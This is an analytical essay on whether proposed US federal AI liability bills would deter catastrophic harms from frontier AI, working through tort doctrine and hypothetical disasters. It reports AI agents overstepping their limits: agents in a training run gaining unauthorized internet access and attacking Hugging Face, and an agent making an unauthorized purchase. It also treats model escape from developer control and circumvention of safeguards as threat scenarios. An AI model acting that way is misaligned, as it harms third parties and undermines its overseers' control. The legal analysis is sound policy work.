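# Would federal AI liability bills deter catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

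## How liability deters, and why rare disasters test it

AI liability is a company's legal responsibility for harm caused by an artificial intelligence system it builds or deploys. Several bills before the US Congress would widen that responsibility or make it easier to enforce, and their sponsors hope to make AI safer as well as compensate victims. Senator Dick Durbin, who introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Josh Hawley, claimed that the bill would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind" (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a release from Hawley's office). The Trump administration also favors liability, as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reported in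 *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

Most of the bills deal with harm to consumers, children or personal data. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also create a small chance of a very large disaster. Whether the threat of lawsuits would lead them to spend enough on preventing one depends on how lawsuits change behavior.

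### The disasters in question

Three kinds of event recur in the federal proposals: an attack with a biological or similar weapon made with a model's help, a large cyberattack, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The most detailed definition is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber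 weapon that is not publicly available, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it. A fall in share prices does not count as property loss. The bill defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

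Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, and it sets the same threshold. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could ask a federal judge to halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The firm adds that the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed so far include no loss on that scale.

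Both texts concern oversight rather than lawsuits, and their thresholds are low compared with the disasters that worry people most. The House bill classes a developer as "very large" only if it has earned $5 billion over three years, so such a company could probably pay for a $1 billion loss. It would be much less likely to be able to cover a $1 trillion loss. That loss corresponds to about 100,000 deaths if a life is valued at roughly $10 million, the figure that the host attributes to US regulators in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with a law professor. Both losses are called catastrophes, but a lawsuit works very differently in each case.

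### What a tort suit is

A tort is an act or omission that causes a legally recognized harm to people or property. The victim (the plaintiff) sues the person or company responsible (the defendant), and if the victim wins, the court orders the defendant to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate the injured, deter harmful conduct and punish wrongdoers. Most tort law is state law, which judges built up case by case, but Congress can override it, which lawyers call preemption.

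Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff a recognized injury. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible, which lawyers call proximate cause. A recent incident shows what a dispute over breach might look like for an AI company. During a training run in mid-2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and datasets. The incident raised questions at a Washington discussion, covered by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, about whether OpenAI had isolated the training environment adequately, watched the agents closely enough and acted fast enough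 once it knew.

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger, for example, must pay for the injuries that follow. Weil uses these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* to argue that courts should treat frontier AI the same way. Product liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products. The victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless.

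Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's loss, so a defendant who negligently does $3,000 of damage to a building owes its owner $3,000. In exceptional cases of egregious conduct, courts may also award punitive damages, which statutes and the Constitution may limit.

### From damages to precautions

The standard formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke adrift in New York harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines. She struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank with her cargo. In deciding whether the barge's owner shared the blame, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended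 on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Liability, he wrote, depends on "whether B is less than L multiplied by P". Care is due when its burden is less than the probability of the harm times its size. Hand put no figures on any of the three, and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

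Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A precaution rarely removes all of it, so the exact comparison is between the precaution's cost and the resulting reduction in expected harm.

A company left to itself has no reason to make that comparison on behalf of strangers. If a developer sells a model to a customer and the model injures a third person, neither party to the sale bears the loss and the price does not reflect it. Economists call such a loss an externality. A company internalizes it when it bears the expected cost of the harm and so takes that cost into account. Liability is one way to bring this about, and the prospect of paying can change a company's behavior before anyone sues. In *Economic Analysis of Law*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2000) gives the example of a party that can spend $500 to cut the harm it would have to pay for from $3,000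 to $2,000. That party will probably spend the $500.

Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm from an accident. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company pays for both its care and any harm, so its expected cost is the same sum and it chooses that level. Under negligence, suppose courts require that same level of care. A company that meets the standard owes nothing, so it gains nothing by spending more. If it spends less, it is liable for the full harm of any accident, so it also chooses the level that is best for society.

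In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a frontier model that has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The developer can halve that chance to 0.1% by spending $300 million on a precaution.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $300 million |
| Expected harm | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Total expected cost to society | $2 billion | $1.3 billion |
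| Developer's expected cost, strict liability | $2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Developer's expected cost, negligence | $2 billion | $300 million |

The precaution costs $300 million and prevents $1 billion in expected harm, so society is better off if the developer takes it. If the developer expects to pay for the harm in full, it will also want to take the precaution under either rule.

The rules differ in who bears the remaining $1 billion of expected harm. The developer bears it under strict liability, but the public bears it under negligence, so the developer may release a model whose benefits do not justify the remaining risk. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes between deciding how carefully to act and deciding whether to act at all. Negligence cases mostly concern how carefully someone acted. Weil observes that a court hearing a car accident case will ask whether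 the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people on the road.

Senator Hawley's claim is more modest than the one in the table. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, he predicted that developers would "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models" if they knew they would be liable for what their agents did, as MeriTalk reported in *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That is plausible, but it is much harder to show that they would spend an extra $300 million to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen.

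### Five conditions for deterrence

The developer in the table takes the precaution because it expects to pay for all of the harm. That expectation depends on five conditions, and a rare disaster makes each of them less likely to hold.

For liability to deter a disaster, the law has to cover the harm. A $1 trillion loss would fall largely on people who had never used the model, and much of it might be lost income rather than injury or property damage. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue. A statute's wording can also leave out some victims. The section on developers in the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, for example, is headed "Developer liability for harm to business or consumer". Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to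 *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Victims must also be able to prove their case. When a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, a deliberate crime comes between the developer's decision and the deaths, and a defendant is normally liable only for injuries it could reasonably anticipate. The panelists in Keith's account expected particular difficulty where a user directs an agent to do wrong, where several parties have modified an open model, or where no person intended the harmful act. There are few precedents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that the law is still unsettled on whether a developer must keep its models from contributing to harm, or whether users are partly responsible for what they tell a model to do.

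For liability to deter, the developer also has to be able to pay the damages. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm might grow.

Timing is the fourth condition. For liability to deter, a company must firmly expect to be sued after a disaster, which requires that somebody be left to sue and some court be open to hear the case. In the AXRP interview, Weil excludes human extinction for this reason, along with any harm disruptive enough to stop the legal system from functioning. Even if the courts survive, delay weakens the incentive. To a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $1 billion saving in expected damages is worth about $386 million today if payment is ten years away. At thirteen years it is worth about $290 million, less than the precaution costs, unless the court adds interest to the award. The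 model bill of the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would allow claims for up to six years after the injury is discovered. This protects people who learn of their injury late, but it may also lengthen the time between the company's decision and the payment.

Finally, managers have to respond to small probabilities. An executive who skips the precaution will see no disaster 499 times out of 500, and will have saved $300 million. The company also can't estimate the probabilities from past experience, because no such loss has yet occurred. The precaution pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.03 percentage points. In the example the true figure is 0.1, so managers who underestimate the effect by a factor of four will reject the precaution in good faith. Weil thinks similar errors by juries are tolerable as long as their awards roughly track the risk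 and are not consistently too high or too low. But managers who believe in their own product may well consistently underestimate the risk.

Limits on what the law covers and on what victims can prove multiply each other. If the law covers half of the loss and victims have an even chance of proving their claim to that half, the developer expects to pay 25 cents for each dollar of harm. Under strict liability, the $300 million precaution would then save it only $250 million in expected damages, so it would skip the precaution. The break-even point is 30 cents on the dollar. Under negligence the break-even point is only 15 cents, because a developer that takes the precaution escapes liability altogether. But that incentive is stronger only if a court would find the developer careless for omitting the precaution. Weil argues that under current law developers are liable only for omitting well-established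 measures that plaintiffs can prove would have prevented the injury. If the precaution is new, a developer may be able to omit it without being found negligent.

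## What the consumer-harm bills would make developers pay for

Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act as S. 2937 in September 2025. Their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots as the most alarming result of careless design. The bill's twelve endorsers include several groups of parents and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. But the bill covers much more than chatbots for children. It applies to any software that uses machine learning or statistical models to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, with no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a frontier model would come under the same rules as a homework app.

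### What counts as harm and as design

The U.S. Senate text lists these harms: damage to property other than the AI product itself, physical injury, illness, death, financial or reputational injury, mental anguish, and a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It also includes losses that result from any of these harms.

The Act's coverage of "financial injury" is important for a large disaster. In a pandemic or a long blackout, many people would lose wages without being physically hurt, and under the Act they could claim those losses, which state courts often leave uncompensated. This could change the decision of the developer in the running example, which skipped the precaution when it expected to pay only 25 cents for each dollar of harm. If the Act raised the share of the loss that the law covers from half to 70%, and victims still had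 an even chance of proving their claims, the developer would expect to pay 35 cents. Under strict liability, the $300 million precaution would then save it $350 million in expected damages.

The definition of design is also unusually broad. It includes the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". Frontier models pick up abilities in training that nobody specified, and this phrase makes it harder for a developer to argue that a dangerous ability was never part of the design. A developer could still make that argument, because the definition begins with a product's "intended or known" characteristics. A claim of defective design also requires a foreseeable risk, so a victim could persuade a court that a surprising skill was part of the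 design and still lose if nobody could have foreseen the danger.

### Four grounds of liability

A claimant must prove one of the following, and must also prove that it was a proximate cause of the harm:

1. The developer failed to take reasonable care over the product's design.
2. The developer failed to take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
3. The developer made an express warranty, meaning a material statement or promise about the product, and the product did not live up to it.
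4. The product was in a defective condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and this made it unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

Warnings do little to prevent AI catastrophes. They work when the reader wants to avoid the harm, as a parent does, but someone planning an attack may find the warning useful.

The warranty ground could cover more cases than its drafters probably intended. The text doesn't require the victim to have bought the product or read the developer's statement. If a company announced that its model would refuse to help with biological weapons, and the model then helped with an attack, the people injured might be able to sue over the broken promise. Companies' lawyers might therefore advise them to promise less.

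Most catastrophe suits would depend on whether the product's design was defective. To show that it was, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". In the running example, the alternative design is the $300 million precaution. It costs less than a third of the expected harm it prevents, so a claimant who could prove those figures would have a strong case. But the evidence would largely be test results and rejected proposals in the developer's own files. The Act waives the requirement to prove an alternative where a design is "manifestly unreasonable", but doesn't define that term.

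Claimants would not always have to prove a specific defect. A court may infer one if the incident is of a kind that "ordinarily" results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. Jamie Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who wrote a critical analysis of the bill, notes that state courts usually also require claimants to rule out other reasonable causes. She also doubts that anything "ordinarily" happens with a large model, because its behavior depends on its training data, its safeguards, where it runs and what the user asks. Her doubt applies even more strongly to a disaster that has never happened before.

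The Act labels its fourth ground strict liability. A developer would be liable for a defective product even if it had "exercised all possible care" and even if the victim was never its customer. This is still narrower than the rule for dynamite, under which the victim need only show that the blasting caused the harm. Here the victim must also show a defect, and Lanphear observes that the bill does not settle what counts as a defect in software. It is also unclear which grounds the alternative-design test covers, because it refers to the first ground, careless design, but uses the words "unreasonably dangerous", which appear only in the fourth. If courts applied the test to both, strict liability would add little to negligence.

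Suppose they did, and suppose the developer in the example had taken its precaution. A 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss would remain. The developer would bear that $1 billion of expected harm under the dynamite rule, but might bear none of it under the Act, because claimants could point to no better design. The Act would then give the developer a reason to take the precaution, but no reason to hold back a model whose benefits were smaller than the remaining expected harm.

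### Who could sue, and for what

Section 301 of the U.S. Senate bill allows suits by the U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and their legal representatives, and classes of individuals, but does not list companies. The bill's findings mention harm to businesses, and its definition of "person" includes corporations. Even so, a court would probably read "individual" to exclude companies, because in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) the Supreme Court held that the same word in another statute meant only human beings. Companies would keep their state-law claims, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict and lets states adopt stronger protections.

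Claimants could seek compensation, legal costs and injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, though the bill sets no amount. An injunction would probably come too late to prevent a first disaster, because the section on developers makes them liable only after a claimant has been harmed. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge halt a model over a foreseeable risk.

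The bill does not require insurance, mention punitive damages or include any provision specific to catastrophes. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, however, a "deployer" may be liable to the same extent. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the AI system, for themselves or for others, which probably includes a cloud company that offers a developer's model to its own customers. That company would have a reason to ask about the developer's safety and finances before signing a contract. But in a deliberate attack, the deployer nearest to the harm may be the attacker.

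Another clause could reduce what a developer owes after an attack. When a developer and a deployer both contribute to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the whole sum from either defendant, but the second half of the phrase seems to limit each defendant to its own share. An attacker who deliberately misuses a model counts as a liable deployer. If a jury attributed 80% of the harm to the attacker, the developer might owe only 20 cents per dollar of harm. If the victim had an even chance of proving the case, the developer would expect to pay 10 cents. That is below the running example's break-even points of 30 cents under strict liability and 15 cents under negligence.

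Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. A developer that expects Congress to pass such a bill therefore already has some reason to be careful.

### The Blackburn draft and the narrower bills

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft in March 2026. Title VII would let attorneys general and private parties sue developers on the same four grounds as the AI LEAD Act, according to her *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Her press release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists this title under "Protecting Children". The draft addresses catastrophic risk mainly through government testing. A different title would have the Department of Energy evaluate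 advanced systems for risks such as loss of control and use as weapons. Developers could not deploy a system until they had complied. Those that refused to take part could face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

The child-safety bills are much narrower. The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors and punish companies whose chatbots draw minors into sexual conversations or push them toward self-harm. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that senators raised the bill's criminal fine to $250,000 per offense before the Judiciary Committee approved it. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would create a federal framework for children's safety and privacy and for parental control, according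 to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Neither bill would make a developer pay for a pandemic or a cyberattack on a power grid. Nor would the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 to let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent.

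Other proposals would remove a defense. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal it in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026), and Blackburn's draft would end it two years after enactment. But Schonander and MacCarthy's *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026) describes it as generally accepted that the shield does not cover generative AI, because the company's own model helps produce the content. Defamation and wrongful death suits are already under way despite Section 230, and one has led to a settlement. Written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee took the same view of the law but urged Congress to clarify it before lower courts extend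 the immunity by mistake. Repeal would thus mostly confirm claimants' existing legal position against developers. It might matter more for websites that host open models posted by other people, since these sites are more like the platforms Congress had in mind.

| Proposal | Harm covered | Standard of liability | Who could bring a case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn draft, Title VII | Property damage; physical, financial, reputational and psychological injury | Negligence, broken warranty, strict liability for defects | US and state attorneys general, private parties | Payment for the harm |
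| GUARD Act, criminal provisions | Sexual conversations with minors; encouragement of self-harm | Criminal offense | Government | Fine of up to $250,000 per offense |
| Personal-data bill | Use of personal data or copyrighted work without consent | Lack of consent | People whose data or work the company used | Damages and injunctions |
| Repeal of Section 230 | None of its own | Depends on other law | Depends on other law | Depends on other law |

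Among the consumer-harm bills, only the Blackburn draft would do much beyond what the AI LEAD Act would, and its liability title closely follows the Act. The Act is therefore the best test of whether a consumer-harm bill could make developers liable for a catastrophe.

### A customer makes a biological weapon

Suppose someone buys access to a frontier model, gets around its safeguards and uses its advice to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. The AI LEAD Act fits this disaster better than it fits most others, because the developer has sold the product, the victims are individuals, and death and illness are plainly harms.

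The developer could not defend itself just by saying that the customer broke its rules, because the Act covers products that are dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Claimants would still need to identify a better design, such as a stronger filter on the model's answers or training data without the most dangerous biology. A competitor's product with that safeguard would be good evidence. If no developer had used it, claimants would have to convince the court that an untried measure was reasonable.

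Plaintiffs should have less trouble proving foreseeability. Several AI executives have warned that their technology could threaten humanity's existence, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* noted. A company that has tested its model for help with biological weapons can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the danger.

Causation is harder to prove, because the victims must show that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without the model. Anyone able to grow and release a pathogen probably had scientific training, equipment and other sources of information. Even if chat logs showed what the model told the attacker, the victims would still need other evidence of what the attacker could have done without its help.

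Courts have sometimes held that a terrorist's decision breaks the causal link between a manufacturer's conduct and the deaths. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued companies that made ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer ingredient in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court applying Oklahoma law upheld the dismissal, treating the bombers' crime as a supervening cause. Another appeals court rejected similar claims over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999). But in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims that Boeing had made cockpit doors too weak to keep hijackers out. He found the danger foreseeable enough for the case to continue but did not decide whether Boeing was liable.

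Like fertilizer, a frontier model has many legitimate uses, and an attacker has to do a lot of further work to turn it into a weapon. But developers add safeguards to keep weapon-makers from getting help, much as an aircraft maker installs a cockpit door to keep intruders out. For victims suing over a failed safeguard, the Boeing case would be the better analogy. The Act's language on foreseeable misuse would help them prove a defect, but it would not settle causation. The Act leaves "proximate cause" undefined, so a court could find a model defective and still treat the terrorist as the only legal cause.

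State law already allows a negligence suit on the same facts, with the same dispute about the attacker's crime. Product liability is less certain. Lanphear notes that US courts traditionally treated software as a service, which often ruled out strict liability, though recent decisions have let some product liability claims against software and AI systems proceed. The Act would make AI a product in every state, open the federal courts and cover lost income. These changes would help victims and somewhat increase what the developer could expect to pay, but the attacker's crime would remain the biggest legal obstacle.

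### Agents break into another company during a test

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face tests a different part of the Act, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and the victim was another company.

The Act's definition of a developer includes a company that builds an AI system for its own use, so the Act does not automatically exclude internal models. The phrase about unexpected behaviors also seems to fit such an incident. But the strict liability ground requires that the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and a model that has never left the developer has not been sold or distributed. The alternative-design test contains the same condition.

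The remaining possible claim is careless design. Because "design" includes testing, a claimant could argue that a developer who ran a dangerous test without proper containment had designed the product carelessly. The developer would reply that containment is a feature of the laboratory, not the model, and that the repeated references to sale show that Congress meant to cover products on the market. The claimant's argument is reasonable, but a court could easily reject it.

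Section 301 probably gives a company like Hugging Face no right to sue, so it would have to rely on other law. People whose data the agents had exposed could bring claims, and an attorney general could seek compensation on their behalf.

State negligence law would serve the company better. It would need to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, but not that there was a sale or a defective product. The Washington panel's questions about isolation, monitoring and speed of response are ordinary questions about breach. No human criminal came between the developer's conduct and the intrusion, and an AI agent is not a legal person, so a court would have little reason to treat the agent's decision as someone else's independent crime. Foreseeability will also be easier to prove in a future case, because every frontier developer now knows that such an escape is possible. The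 company's main difficulty might be recovering lost revenue, as opposed to the cost of damaged systems or data.

This gap matters for catastrophic risk because a developer may use its most capable models internally for some time before selling them, and a model escaping its developer's control is one of the three disasters that recur in federal proposals. If an escaped model shut down hospitals, injured patients would at least have the right to sue under the Act, but they would face the same argument about sale or distribution. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that two later bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, address hacking by agents directly.

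### A stolen or open model attacks the power grid

In the third disaster, a criminal group runs a frontier model on its own computers and uses it to cause a long blackout. The developer may have published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, or the group may have stolen them.

Publishing weights is a form of distribution, and the Act covers distribution even when it is free. The victims would have to identify an alternative design that protected the public after the weights were published. A filter on the developer's servers would not qualify, because the attackers don't use those servers. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests may not be enough, since attackers can retrain it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might qualify. The victims might also argue that the developer should have kept the weights private, but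 a court could treat that as a decision about whether to release the product, not as an alternative design.

The developer could try to blame the attackers' changes to the model. The U.S. Senate bill excuses a developer from strict liability for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification", but only if the modification "was not authorized or reasonably anticipated by the developer". Developers of open models know that people strip out safeguards, so this defense looks weak. It would be somewhat stronger if the license had forbidden such changes, because the wording does not make clear whether a modification that is unauthorized but anticipated qualifies.

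Theft of a model is much harder to fit into the Act. The developer has not sold or distributed the stolen copy. If the developer had sold access to the same model, victims could point to those sales, but customers would have used the model through filters that the thieves didn't face. The security of the developer's computers failed, and the Act's definition of design doesn't mention security.

Under state law, victims could allege that the developer had guarded the weights negligently. Courts have disagreed for decades about a similar case, in which an owner leaves the keys in a car and a thief takes it and runs someone over. Some have let the victim sue the owner if the theft and the crash were foreseeable, while others have treated the thief as the only legal cause. A developer that knew its model could disable a power grid would have a more obvious duty to secure the weights than a car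 owner has to secure the keys, but no settled rule guarantees that a court would agree.

The blackout also shows that victims' claims would fare differently under the Act and state law. Under the Act, households could claim for spoiled food and lost wages if they proved one of the four grounds. State law would probably reject many of the wage claims. A utility could sue for damaged equipment under state law, but probably not under the Act. A factory that lost only a month's production would have a weak claim under either. In a $1 trillion blackout, losses like the factory's could be very large, and a developer that ignored them would spend too little on preventing blackouts even if every other victim won.

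### Where the bills stand

None of these bills is close to becoming law in its present form. Unpassed bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In June 2026 the AI LEAD Act was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*, and LegiPlex, a legislative tracker, listed no companion bill. Lanphear thought the Act unlikely to pass as written, and recalled that a filibuster had blocked a proposed national product liability law in the 1980s. Blackburn had not formally introduced her draft when Barnes & Thornburg described it in March.

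The child-safety bills have moved further. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 in April. In August another committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, though the House had passed its own version (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Full repeal of Section 230 has less support, and senators of both parties largely rejected it at a March hearing (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

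There is still interest in a broader duty of safe design. In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators were discussing legislation to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the November elections then gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. They also mention the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders that wants AI liability rules alongside incident reporting and government power to halt dangerous models.

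A Democratic majority does not guarantee a liability law. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Hawley could be one of them. Durbin did not run for re-election, so someone else would have to take over his bill. President Trump could also veto any bill that passed. Bessent and Sacks have spoken in favor of liability, but they were defending existing law rather than a new federal right to sue.

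Whoever reintroduces the Act could fix two of its gaps with small changes. Adding companies to section 301 would let a victim like Hugging Face sue. Extending the defect tests to models that a developer uses internally would cover the period before release. Rewriting the law on criminal third parties would be harder, because Congress would have to decide how much responsibility a developer should bear for what terrorists do with its product.

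## Whether suits over everyday harms would also reduce catastrophic risk

Most current injury suits against AI developers concern chatbots and their users. The AI LEAD Act would make such suits easier to bring, and its supporters expect it to change how companies build AI in general. For example, the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, argues in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* that clear liability would give developers a reason to design AI responsibly from the outset.

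If that is right, suits over everyday harms could prevent disasters even if no disaster victim ever won a case. But this would work only if the measures that protect a company from chatbot suits also make its models less likely to help with weapons, hack into computers or escape control.

### How small suits could help

A single weakness can cause both small and large losses. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission, even though OpenAI had built safeguards against such irreversible actions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, points out that the same failure might have allowed much larger unauthorized purchases. A developer that fixed the safeguard to avoid complaints about small purchases would also have reduced the risk of large ones.

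Developers can also use some of the same logs, reviewers and testing time to look for many kinds of danger. In the running example, the developer skipped the $300 million precaution because it saved only $250 million in expected damages. If the precaution also saved $60 million in expected damages owed to chatbot users, the total saving would be $310 million, and the developer would take the precaution. So consumer suits could matter even if the sums were fairly small, provided the precaution was already close to paying for itself.

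Monitoring is probably the best example of a precaution against both everyday and catastrophic harms. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, according to the authorities. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI. In one suit, the plaintiffs say the company's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months before the attack. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI closed the account, but the shooter opened a second one that the company says it discovered only after the attack. If the suits led OpenAI to get better at catching banned users who return, it would also be more likely to catch a customer trying to make a pathogen. Better monitoring would not help with a stolen or open model, which runs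 outside the developer's servers.

Suits can also expose internal records, because plaintiffs can demand documents and question employees under oath. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the police and that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Evidence about who made the decision would be useful beyond this case, since the same people might later have to respond to a warning about a biological weapon. Courts can also act quickly. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI about a week to hand over a man's chat logs to a woman who feared he would attack her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

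Polinsky and Shavell, two prominent critics of product liability, acknowledge in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that suits may publicize a danger that regulators and the press would otherwise have missed. But the public may learn little if the parties settle before trial or agree to keep the records confidential.

The last argument is that suits over everyday harms could set precedents for suits over catastrophic ones. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that a chatbot app could be a product, which let her claims of defective design go ahead. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, however, the ruling covers defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions within it. If a model gave someone information used in a biological attack, the victims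 could argue that the developer had left out a filter, but the developer would reply that their complaint was really about the information.

Rulings in suits over crimes by users would help disaster victims more. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) describes two such suits. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, although prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack. Both suits raise the question of whether a developer must pay when a user meant to do harm, which would be the hardest question for victims of a biological attack.

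In the running example, if favorable rulings raised victims' chance of proving their case from one in two to two in three, the developer would expect to pay 33 cents per dollar of harm instead of 25, and would take the precaution. Unfavorable rulings would have the opposite effect. If an appeals court held that a gunman was the only legal cause of his victims' deaths, developers would cite that decision in their defense after a much larger attack.

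State governments have already brought some catastrophe-related conduct into consumer cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly over the company's claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite rogue agents and the company's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The states also allege that OpenAI broke a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. These suits could therefore put pressure on a developer over conduct that the AI LEAD Act may not cover, although the company might respond by promising less.

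### Why the effort may go elsewhere

The cheapest way to avoid another suit is usually to fix the particular problem that led to the last one. Haykel describes how an Amazon Alexa device told a child in 2021 to plug a charger halfway into an outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Amazon quickly blocked similar answers. A chatbot company can likewise add an age check, a warning or a filter for conversations about suicide.

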